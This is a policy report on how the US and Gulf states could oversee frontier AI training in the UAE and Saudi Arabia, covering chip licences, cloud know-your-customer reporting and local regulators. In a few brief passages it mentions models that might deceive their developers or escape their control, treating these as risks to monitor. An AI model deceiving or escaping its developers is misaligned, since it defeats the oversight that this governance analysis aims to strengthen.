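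Whether a supplier needs a licence depends on the destination, who controls the recipient, and what the recipient will do with the chips. In some cases the last test already covers training. Under a policy of May 2025, a supplier may need a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that the chips will be used to train a model for a Chinese party for a military-intelligence or mass-destruction purpose. Covington notes that the policy also covers Americans who provide services for such training. The policy would not cover a commercial model that might escape its developer's control, because the model would serve neither purpose.

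BIS can also attach conditions to a licence. In 2024 it let Microsoft send chips to a facility in the UAE as part of the company's partnership with G42. GIXtools' *US approves export of AI chips to UAE amid Microsoft-G42 partnership* reports that the licence denied people from China and other countries under US arms embargoes access to the chips and the building. Microsoft also had to stop people linked to the Chinese government from using the chips to train models. A licence can therefore restrict who trains models in a foreign data centre after the chips arrive.

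The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction for breaking such a condition, so a breach involving a $1 billion order could cost up to $2 billion. By comparison, California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

### From licences to approved buyers

Suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE since October 2023. In 2024 BIS began letting foreign data centres apply once for "Validated End User" status and then receive chips without a licence for each shipment. ThePrint reported that American officials would work with the data centres and host governments on security. Washington was mainly concerned that China might obtain chips through the Gulf, and G42 had historic ties to China.

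The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further, requiring a licence for the best AI chips worldwide and capping most countries' purchases. The Carnegie Endowment describes it as an attempt to keep the largest clusters in the United States and a few close allies, while using chips to persuade other governments to adopt American standards. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told BIS not to enforce it.

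The UAE still had to wait until October 2025, when the administration approved exports to the country, but only for American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. G42 and the Saudi company Humain received their own approvals in November. These depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the Commerce Department to publish. Until it does, outsiders can't rule out that the approvals require the companies to report training runs.

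The National (2026) reported in February that G42 also planned a voluntary framework for securing American chips throughout their use, with cryptographic tracking and checks on end users. After a meeting in March, the State Department promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

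### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies. It also removed the UAE from two groups of countries that face extra controls over missile technology and over chemical and biological weapons. Still, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, exempts only approved recipients from the licence requirement for AI chips.

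| Recipient in the UAE | Access to advanced AI chips | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | None |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud company | No licence needed | 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | None |
| MGX, the Emirati investment fund | Licence needed, with favourable review | Not applicable |
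| Other companies | Licence needed unless BIS approves them | Not applicable |

Both the final recipient and every end user must have approval. OpenAI could use G42's chips at Stargate UAE because both companies are on the list. Anthropic is not on the list, so it would have to seek approval or a licence to install its own chips in the country. It could probably still rent computing time from Microsoft, because BIS has generally treated remote access as a service, not as an export of the machine.

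State-owned companies don't count as government agencies under the rule. It is less clear whether the public research institute behind the Falcon models counts as one. If it does, it could buy chips without a licence indefinitely.

None of the rule's conditions concerns the safety of the models that approved recipients train. These recipients don't have to report incidents, tell the US government about a large training run or let a safety institute test the model. The rule also doesn't limit how many chips they can buy. When other companies seek approval, officials must consider national security and foreign policy, including the applicant's record of complying with export controls. Officials could treat a dangerous model as a national security matter, but the rule doesn't require them to.

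The exemption may also weaken the reporting requirements that came with G42's earlier approval. If G42 no longer needs a licence, BIS can't attach conditions to one. The published rule doesn't carry over the general duty to report, though the two governments may have kept some requirements in private undertakings. Restrictions on Chinese users and military uses still apply.

Saudi Arabia has no such exemption. It remains in the country group for missile concerns, which the UAE has left, so Humain still needs licences, and BIS could add safety conditions to them. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) predicts that the UAE rule will become the template if Washington offers other Gulf states similar treatment. If Saudi Arabia received that treatment, the United States would lose the chance to set safety conditions through licences there too.

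### Did the United States get enough in return?

The government's stated reasons were mostly military and commercial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's defence partnership with the United States and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It also cites the UAE's commitment to prevent diversion and to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American data centres. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also linked the decision to the UAE's growing role in Washington's Iran strategy.

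Critics thought the United States had given away too much. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) wrote in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that the rule gave G42 "near-unfettered access" to chips and that it was unclear what Washington had received in return. Combs (2026) reported in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected some of the commentary on the rule as inaccurate and argued that the UAE's new export status would strengthen AI security.

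"Near-unfettered" is a little strong, since G42's approval lasts only 270 days and it still can't supply the chips to Chinese companies. But the criticism is hard to answer when it comes to model safety. Emirati money may help build data centres in Texas, and better safeguards may keep chips from China, but neither would give American officials a way to find out what someone was training in Abu Dhabi.

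In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said American cloud companies would own and operate the vast majority of the computing power in the UAE deal, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. If they did, American law could reach most of that computing power through them. The July rule makes that outcome less certain, because G42 can now buy as many chips for itself as it can afford and Nvidia is willing to sell.

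The expiry date could restore some American authority. G42 and Core42 keep their exemption automatically only if they "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. Otherwise they must apply to keep it. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define "become U.S. companies". Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* (2026) reported that G42 planned to become American, and The Next Web wrote that its US ownership was under discussion.

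If G42's parent reincorporated in Delaware, Congress could regulate it as an American company even if Emiratis still owned all of it. The parent would remain an Emirati company if American investors only bought shares in it. Reincorporation would do more for oversight than any other part of the July rule, but G42 would have few federal safety duties until Congress created some, and its data centres would still be in the UAE.

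### The global rule that the administration dropped

The Commerce Department considered a broader system in early 2026. A draft rule would have divided exports into tiers, with thresholds at 1,000 and 200,000 chips and heavier requirements for larger orders. Foreign buyers would have had to invest as much in the United States as they spent on AI infrastructure at home.

Those thresholds would have separated small clusters from potential frontier ones fairly well. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, while 200,000 chips would need less than six days. The first phase of Stargate UAE, expected to have roughly 100,000 chips, would have been in the middle tier. A condition that applied only above 200,000 chips would not have covered it, even though it could pass California's threshold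 in 12 days.

The department withdrew the draft in March 2026, and an American official said it had never progressed beyond an early stage. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer planned a replacement for the Diffusion Rule. By then BIS had still not formally repealed the rule, and used its worldwide licence requirement as the legal basis for continuing to control chips sent to unapproved buyers in the UAE.

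BIS has since added narrower controls. Its November 2026 rule, best known for restricting Chinese companies' remote use of chips, also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster notes that recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are excluded from this requirement if the exporter reports the transaction. In these countries, as in the UAE, an American company can often avoid a licence that a local one would need. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expected much closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres.

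### Could a licence require safety testing?

BIS could probably put safety conditions in a chip licence under its present powers. It might require the recipient to report any training run above 10^26 FLOP before it starts, keep logs, and give CAISI access to the model before anyone uses it. The recipient would have to write the same terms into its customer contracts. The 2018 Act lets BIS control goods for broad reasons of national security and foreign policy, and those reasons could cover the risk from a model that could help make a biological weapon. CAISI is also in the Commerce Department, so BIS would not need to build its own testing team.

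BIS has also imposed intrusive conditions before. In April 2018 it banned American companies from supplying the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE, which had broken an earlier settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. ZTE announced within a month that its main operations had stopped. To get the ban lifted, it paid $1 billion, placed another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and agreed to keep a compliance team chosen by BIS in place for ten years. A similar team at an Emirati developer could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments, if BIS included people who understood AI training.

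The hardest objection to answer is that these terms are unfair. The United States has no comparable safety law for its own developers, so Humain could reasonably ask why it must submit a model for testing when xAI, using the same kind of chips in Tennessee, can refuse. Washington could impose the terms anyway, but a host with another supplier might buy elsewhere. The terms would be much easier to defend if Congress first imposed the same duties on American developers.

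Safety conditions would also work only for recipients that need a licence. BIS would have to change the UAE rule before imposing them on G42 or OpenAI there. It could do that quickly, because export control rules are exempt from the usual public notice and comment requirements. The November rule took effect three days after BIS first made it public.

### What an American operator adds

An American operator gives the United States a basis for jurisdiction even over chips that have already left the country. Richardson and colleagues describe how operators could keep records, check AI companies' claims about their use of computing power, and enforce rules on those companies.

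Their catalogue of 775 projects shows how often the opportunity might arise. American companies operated only 18 percent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 percent of the total investment, which implies that they were on average about four times as expensive as the others.

| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of all investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
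|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Host country's own | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | About 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

The researchers used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for projects in 193 countries and found some in 123. They checked the underlying sources by hand and ran other searches where Perplexity found nothing clear. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there. The projects, some of them not yet built, were worth a total of $360 billion.

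If the classifications are right, American operators' share of this sample is at least 48 percent. It would reach 84 percent only if every unidentified operator were American, which is very unlikely. How well the sample represents the world is a bigger uncertainty. The standard search was for "sovereign compute projects", so it may have missed ordinary commercial data centres, many of which American companies run. Public reports also often omitted a project's cost, and spending is a poor measure of computing power when some of it pays for land and buildings.

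The data predate almost all of the Gulf's plans for frontier-scale clusters, but Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators in Saudi Arabia, one of only five countries with that mix. At Stargate UAE, the United States should have two operators to regulate, OpenAI and Oracle.

BIS has less power over these operators than over chips. The 2018 Act lets it control what Americans do abroad only in certain fields, such as nuclear weapons, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and support for foreign military or intelligence services. Monitoring a commercial training run for signs that the model might deceive its developer would be hard to fit into any of these fields. Congress would probably need to pass a law to require Oracle to report or stop such a run in Abu Dhabi. Even then, Oracle could report on a developer other than OpenAI only if it knew which customer was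 using the chips.

The host could also replace an American operator with a local one. BIS could guard against this by making an American operator a condition of the chip licence. G42 doesn't currently need a licence, so this requirement would have to come from a contract or a new rule.

### Leverage after delivery

The United States can still withhold further shipments after chips reach Abu Dhabi. Just Security suggested in 2025 that officials could slow down licences, add monitoring conditions or reopen the Gulf deals if they became dissatisfied. To withhold chips from G42, BIS would now have to remove G42's exemption or let it expire, and neither step would recover the chips G42 already has.

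An embargo would take a long time to disable a cluster. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had required a replacement, the cluster would have lost about 9 percent of its chips in a year. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would still have more than 90,000 working after a year with no spares or new supplies.

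An embargo would hurt a host sooner by causing it to fall behind other developers. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a cluster that can match today's largest run in four months would need 20 months to match the largest run a year from now. An embargo could therefore keep a host from staying at the frontier, but it would not stop a dangerous run due to finish in three weeks.

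The United States could also forbid American companies to service the machines. A provision called General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from knowingly dealing with controlled goods that were part of an export violation, including by repairing them. If a recipient had broken its licence, Nvidia would have to stop sending engineers and parts. Existing software would keep working, however, and local staff could do some repairs. The prohibition would help less against a developer that was training a dangerous model but had followed every export rule.

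American officials can do some checks on delivered chips. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE and works with local authorities to monitor sensitive goods. With the host's permission, an officer could visit a data centre and compare the servers' serial numbers with shipping records to look for missing chips.

Checking a chip's location remotely would be cheaper than visiting it. A trusted server nearby sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways, so a reply that arrives after two milliseconds must come from within 200 kilometres. A server in Dubai would wait at least 25 milliseconds for a reply over fibre from a chip in western China, about 2,500 kilometres away.

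Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. To make a chip seem nearer, a smuggler would need to copy its secret key to a device near the server, which a well-designed chip should make difficult. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, proposed to require location checks on exported AI chips. Nvidia later developed optional software for this purpose.

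Location checks would help enforce a licence that required chips to stay in a declared data centre. They could also give governments a reliable count of the chips at each site, which might be useful under a training limit. They would not show whether the chips were training a model or serving customers. Shutting chips down remotely would need a separate mechanism, and Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no "kill switch" and should never have one.

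## Must cloud providers identify and report foreign customers' training runs?

No American law in force in December 2026 requires a cloud provider to tell the government that a foreign customer is training a large model. The Biden administration proposed such a duty in January 2024 but never made it final, and President Trump revoked the order it was based on a year later. The closest existing requirement is in the November 2026 export rule, which makes data centres find out whether their large customers are Chinese. An Emirati developer could rent enough chips to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP without anyone having to report it to the US government.

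### Two executive orders

The first rules on foreign cloud customers targeted foreign hackers who rented American servers, used them to steal data, and moved to new ones before investigators could catch up. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which required the Commerce Department to propose rules making American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. The order covers infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which a customer rents servers, storage and networks and runs its own software on them. A developer that rents chips to train a model is usually buying this kind of service.

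In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 also directed the department to require a report whenever a foreign customer used an American provider to train a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Until the department set its own technical conditions, this covered any model that needed more than 10^26 operations to train and was trained on a cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. The stated concern was still hacking, but a test based on compute would apply to a frontier model built for any purpose.

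### The January 2024 proposal

Both orders led to one draft rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have applied to any American company that offered IaaS, including resellers. BIS counted about 25 direct providers in the United States and put the upper limit at 1,837 companies, assuming every American telecommunications reseller also resold computing.

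The draft excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American providers because commenters had argued that including them would go beyond the 2021 order. This would have left a large gap in the Gulf. Oracle would have had to report a large training run on chips it rented out in Abu Dhabi, but its Emirati subsidiary would not have had to report the run if the subsidiary had signed the contract.

Each provider would have needed a written programme for identifying customers. The provider would collect each customer's name, postal and email addresses, telephone numbers, IP addresses, and means and source of payment. For a corporate customer, it would also identify the beneficial owners, meaning any individual who held at least 25 percent of the company or had substantial control over it. Providers would have to verify these details only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. They would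 have to keep the records for two years after someone last used the account or the provider closed it.

Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that a provider would have had to report when it had "knowledge" of a deal that resulted, or could result, in the training of a covered model. Knowledge included awareness of a high probability of such a deal. Officials could have inferred that awareness from wilful blindness, so a provider could not have avoided the duty by declining to ask why a customer wanted 50,000 chips.

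The report would have identified the customer and disclosed that the training run existed. BIS asked the public what else it should require. Officials would have known who was training a large model, which is enough to start asking questions, but they would not have known whether the model was dangerous.

The draft handled foreign resellers through their American suppliers. These resellers were foreign companies that held accounts with American providers and resold some of the computing. A reseller would have to identify its own customers and report their large training runs to the American provider, which would pass the reports to BIS. If evidence showed that a reseller was not running its identification programme, the provider would have 30 days to end the relationship. BIS could thus influence foreign companies without regulating them directly, since those that refused to comply would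 lose their American supply.

That method works only when a foreign company depends on an American cloud. Mondaq noted that the draft, on its face, did not apply to non-American providers. G42 would have had to report on customers to whom it resold Microsoft's computing, but not on those who rented its own chips.

### What the revocation left

BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The reports on training runs and the duties for foreign resellers both came from that order, so they lost their legal basis. The identity checks came from Trump's 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect. That order still appears to be in force, but it directs the Commerce Department rather than cloud providers, and the department does not seem to have issued a final rule. The administration could finish the identity rule under the 2021 order, but it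 would need a new order or an act of Congress to bring back the training reports.

Two other proposals from 2024 also failed. In one of them, published in September, BIS proposed requiring American developers to report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations and on very large clusters. The requirement would have covered companies organised under American law and their foreign branches, so an American developer would still have had to report training runs in Abu Dhabi. The proposal also relied on Executive Order 14110, and it never took effect.

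The other was California's SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the same month. When a customer rented enough computing to train a frontier model, the operator of a large cluster would have had to identify the customer, ask about its business purpose, assess whether it intended to train such a model, and be able to quickly shut down the machines the customer was renting. Unlike the federal draft, the bill covered American customers as well as foreign ones. SB 53 has no equivalent duty.

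### Customer checks in the export rules

Since 2025 the US government has checked cloud customers mainly through export controls, which focus on links to China and other arms-embargoed countries. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. This guidance made it difficult for BIS to apply export controls to cloud customers, and a company in Beijing could therefore rent chips that nobody could legally sell to it.

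The May 2025 policy on chips for military or weapons-related training partly addressed this by making suppliers consider what a cloud provider's customers would do. BIS also listed warning signs for suppliers, such as a data centre that could not show it had the power and cooling to run the chips it was ordering. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications to export some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. One condition was that Chinese buyers have know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. This duty was more explicit than any BIS placed on American cloud companies at the time.

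The November 2026 rule goes much further. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires data centres and chip exporters to look into their customers' direct and indirect ownership. If a data centre starts supplying Chinese-owned companies with more computing than is permitted after its chips arrive, the owner, operator or other party responsible for the change must get a licence.

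The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, according to Morrison Foerster, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading one customer across several connected buildings. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future chips. The firm also calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so operators may challenge BIS if it tries to punish them for those rentals.

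This rule applies to operators that the 2024 proposal left out, including state-owned ones, because the duty depends on the use of American chips. G42 has to find out whether a large customer has a Chinese parent, but not what a French or Saudi customer is training. If it turns Chinese customers away, BIS may learn nothing about any of its customers. A similar rule with a different trigger, such as any run above 10^26 FLOP, could require foreign operators to report frontier training to the US government.

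### Bills before Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department a firmer legal basis. It would let BIS require a licence for remote access to controlled technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). BIS could then regulate rentals directly instead of through the delivery or use of the hardware. According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill covers foreign access over a network from somewhere other than the item's location, if the access poses a serious national security risk.

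The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from Senator David McCormick. The House bill was still in committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, and there has been no sign of a Senate vote since. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they pass first.

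The Act would let BIS require a foreign customer to get a licence before renting, say, 10,000 advanced chips, and BIS could attach safety conditions to that licence. The Act itself would not require anyone to report a training run. BIS would still have to show that the rental posed a serious national security risk, which would be easier for a model that might help people make weapons than for one whose main danger was that it might deceive its developer.

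A more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act, would allow cloud companies to voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June 2026. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids providers to give customers' records to the government without legal process, although it has exceptions for consent and for emergencies. An American provider worried about a customer's training run might therefore hesitate to report it. The bill would help such a provider, but it would not require providers to look for misuse.

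### Why researchers want to use cloud providers

Cloud providers are useful to regulators because they deal with a developer before training begins and control the machines during it. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require providers to keep records and report high-risk customers above a compute threshold. The government would adjust the threshold as technology changed. It would need enough skilled staff to design and enforce the scheme with industry, and would have to persuade other countries to adopt compatible rules.

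Egan and Heim argued that such a scheme would be more precise than existing controls. A ban on chip exports affects everyone in the importing country, including hospitals and universities, whereas a cloud provider can refuse or report a single customer.

Heim, Fist and colleagues developed the argument in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) and proposed several roles for providers, including the record-keeping, checking and enforcement that Richardson and colleagues also describe. A provider could confirm, for example, that a run declared at 8 × 10^25 FLOP had stayed below 10^26. It could also suspend a customer that broke the rules. A regulator could use suspension to stop a run at a cluster in Abu Dhabi without entering the building, provided that the operator obeyed.

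The proposal resembles the rules that require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Cloud providers have a less clear task in one respect, because they have to estimate the size of a training run, whereas a bank knows the amount of a payment.

### What a provider can and cannot infer

A provider can work out an upper limit on a customer's training compute from the bill, which shows the type of chip, how many the customer rented and for how long. The true figure is usually no more than half of that limit, and may be close to zero if the chips sat idle.

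Hardware readings can help a provider work out what a customer is running. Most providers can measure how busy the chips are, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them. Ordinary training produces heavy, regular traffic between the chips for weeks. A service with human users usually gets busier and quieter over the day and receives many separate requests from outside. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued that providers can often use such information, most of which they already have, to identify the type of work and the amount of computing without reading the customer's data or code.

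A provider can't tell from these readings what the model will be able to do, which data the developer used or whether anyone has tested it. Reinforcement learning is also hard to recognise, because if the provider's chips only generate the model's attempts, the work may look like a busy chatbot. If a customer rents whole machines and controls all the software on them, the provider may have little more than the power readings. Customers could also add dummy work to disguise a run, though this would be expensive on thousands of chips.

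### Ways around a reporting duty

A customer could split its work among providers so that none sees enough to report. This is difficult for ordinary training but much easier for reinforcement learning. A regulator could require reports at a lower threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, and add up each customer's use across providers. It would then receive many more reports about harmless projects, and its totals would still omit work done with providers that the rule didn't cover.

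Shell companies are another problem. Under the 2024 draft, five partners who each owned 20 percent of a customer would all have fallen below the ownership threshold. The test of substantial control might still have identified whoever was in charge, if the provider could find out. Commenters had warned BIS that capable attackers would evade identity checks. That warning is persuasive for someone who rents a few servers with a stolen credit card, but less so for frontier training, because a provider will investigate a customer that wants to spend tens of millions of dollars, at least to check that it can pay.

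The loss of privacy is a more serious drawback. Developers treat their training plans as trade secrets, and a Saudi company might not want American officials to know when its next model is due. Some commenters told BIS that restrictions on foreign accounts could drive customers to providers based outside the United States. A report limited to the customer's identity and the approximate size of the run would reveal less than the logs that evaluators need, but American companies could still lose some business.

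The hardest case is when the host state owns the provider. Suppose G42 rented a cluster to an Emirati state developer. G42 would know more about the run than any foreign official, but its owners would have no obvious reason to share that information with the US government, and Emirati law could forbid it. If G42 had to report to an Emirati regulator, the information would stay within the same government. If a state developer trained on its own chips, as Humain might, there would be no separate provider to report the run.

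The international part of Egan and Heim's proposal therefore matters most in the Gulf. If a host country refused to cooperate, Washington could apply the kind of pressure described in the November rule, in which BIS says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter licensing. So far, BIS has made this threat only over Chinese access to chips.

### A customer with 20,000 chips

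A foreign customer who rents 20,000 B200 chips for 60 days (5.18 million seconds) could perform 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold, if each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second.

The provider could not tell from the 28.8 million chip-hours on its bill whether the run had passed 10^26. The total would be about 7 × 10^25 if the chips ran at 30 percent of their peak speed, and 1.2 × 10^26 at 50 percent. To find out, the provider would need to measure how fast the chips had run or ask the customer.

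Executive Order 14110 might not have covered this run anyway. At 16-bit precision, 20,000 B200s have a combined peak speed of 4.6 × 10^19 operations a second, less than half the threshold in the order's temporary definition. The run would have been covered only if the rented chips were part of a larger cluster and officials measured the whole cluster, or if BIS had set a lower threshold. The middle column of the table assumes that the final rule would have covered a run of this size.

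| Who rents from whom | Who would have reported under the 2024 draft | Who must report the run today |
|---|---|---|
| An Emirati developer rents from Oracle in Texas | Oracle | Nobody |
| An Emirati developer rents from Oracle's Emirati subsidiary in Abu Dhabi | Nobody | Nobody |
| An Emirati developer rents Oracle's computing through a Singaporean reseller | The reseller, through Oracle | Nobody |
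| An Emirati developer rents G42's own chips in Abu Dhabi | Nobody | Nobody |
| A developer with a Chinese parent rents G42's own chips in Abu Dhabi | Nobody | Nobody, but the rental requires a licence |

In the last case, the rental would be about 60 times the limit in the November rule, so BIS would probably learn of it from a licence application, unless the parties hid the customer's ownership or ignored the rule. In the other four cases, no provider would have to report the training run to anyone, though the developer might have to notify the European Commission if it planned to sell the model in Europe.

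At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, the rental would cost about $86 million, so senior people at the provider would almost certainly know who the customer was. If BIS revived the 2024 draft, it would receive that information in the first and third cases. To get it from Oracle's subsidiary, BIS would have to extend the duty to American companies' foreign subsidiaries. For G42's own chips, it would need a rule that applied to the hardware itself, as the November rule does, and a way to check G42's compliance.

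## What can regulators in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and other host states oversee?

Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has a law that requires developers of frontier models to test them or report on their risks. Either government could stop a training run in its territory, since it controls the land and the electricity supply. But no regulator in either country is responsible for looking for dangerous models, and a regulator that found a problem at G42 or Humain would have to overrule some of the most powerful people in the state.

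### Federal regulators in the UAE

Omar Al Olama has been the UAE's minister for artificial intelligence since 2017. His office mainly wrote strategies and promoted the technology. The country's 2024 AI charter lists 12 principles, including safety and human oversight, but sets no penalties for ignoring them.

In June 2026 the government replaced the office with a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, led by Al Olama and reporting directly to the Cabinet (Ata, 2026, *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*). The authority's mandate includes proposing policies and legislation (GCC Business News, *UAE to establish Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority*), so it could draft a frontier safety law, but others would have to enact it.

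The authority also has to promote AI. In April 2026 the Cabinet set a goal of moving half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority* notes. That target gives officials more reason to worry about slow adoption than about what a developer is training in Abu Dhabi.

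The new authority also absorbed the Emirates Data Office, which the government had created to enforce the federal data protection law. The law took effect in January 2022, but the office never became fully operational, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). The firm adds that the old division of responsibilities left questions about jurisdiction and enforcement unresolved.

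A working data protection regulator can have some power over AI companies. In 2023 Italy's regulator forced OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. An Emirati equivalent could ask a developer what personal data it had used to train a model in Abu Dhabi. It would have no grounds to act against a model that was dangerous for reasons unrelated to personal data. The UAE's data protection law also exempts government bodies that process personal data.

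### The Cyber Security Council's test lab

The UAE's Cyber Security Council sets national cybersecurity policy, including for AI and cloud computing. In May 2026 it announced a National AI Test and Validation Lab with Cisco and a local company, Open Innovation AI, which described the lab as already operational (Open Innovation AI, 2026). The lab tests AI systems for data leaks, tampering with model weights, and weaknesses that let users bypass safeguards. It also assesses the risks of letting AI agents use software tools. Systems that pass receive a national certification mark.

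The lab is the closest thing the UAE has to a safety institute, but the announcement does not mention testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or might deceive its developer. The lab offers its services to developers who want to show, before selling their products, that they meet national requirements. Testing therefore appears to be voluntary, and a developer that kept a model for internal use would have no reason to submit it.

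The lab's planned workload also suggests that its tests will be fairly simple. Open Innovation AI's chief executive expects it to analyse tens to hundreds of thousands of agents a year. Even 50,000 a year would be about 140 a day, which only automated checks could handle. By contrast, a careful evaluation of one frontier model can take a skilled team weeks. Cisco has an interest in the results, because it supplies the lab's network and some of its testing software and is a partner in Stargate UAE.

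### The financial free zones

The UAE has two financial free zones, Abu Dhabi Global Market and the Dubai International Financial Centre. Each has its own courts, company register and data protection rules. Federal criminal law applies in the zones, but most federal civil and commercial law does not. Dubai's zone has had binding rules since 2023 for AI systems that process personal data.

An AI company could register in Abu Dhabi's financial zone and train its models in a data centre elsewhere in the emirate. The zone's officials would have its company filings and could fine it for mishandling personal data, but they would have no obvious authority over the data centre. In November 2026 a federal decree-law allowed firms in the financial zones to serve customers in the rest of the country (Jain, 2026, *UAE eases rules for financial free zones to do business on mainland*). If the change covers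 AI companies as well as banks and funds, it would make this arrangement more practical.

### Abu Dhabi's AI council

The most powerful AI body in the UAE may belong to the emirate of Abu Dhabi rather than the federal government. The constitution leaves the seven emirates all powers it does not give to the federation, and Abu Dhabi controls its own land and energy supply. In January 2024 its ruler, who is also the UAE's president, created the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. The founding law made the council responsible for policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues law*.

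According to a later Abu Dhabi Media Office notice, *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues resolution*, the council drives AI regulation in the emirate and leads funding and investment programmes. The Straits Times reported that the council's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun, the national security adviser, who controls G42. The other ten members include G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and Khaldoon Al Mubarak of Mubadala, which has invested in G42. Another member, Faisal Al Bannai, heads the government body that oversees the institute that developed the Falcon models.

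The council therefore makes policy for companies and institutes whose leaders sit on it. If it considered a rule that would delay a G42 training run, its chairman would have to weigh the model's risks against his own company's interests. He is also the national security adviser, and might see a more capable Emirati model as good for the country's security. G42 has a voluntary safety framework, but outsiders could not expect the council to enforce it strictly.

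### Saudi Arabia's regulators

Saudi Arabia's main AI regulator is the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), founded in 2019. According to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026), SDAIA's three agencies write data rules, run national data infrastructure, and research and deploy AI. SDAIA has more technical experience than most regulators because it developed ALLaM, an Arabic language model that Humain later took over. It also enforces the Saudi data protection law, which allows fines of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million).

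CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* found that the kingdom had no AI-specific law and had not announced a formal process to enact one. SDAIA has mostly issued guidance. In its latest major document, the National AI Risk Management Framework of July 2026, it asks organisations to score each risk by probability and impact. The framework covers general-purpose models, according to Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia’s AI risk management framework means for organisations*, but it is not binding.

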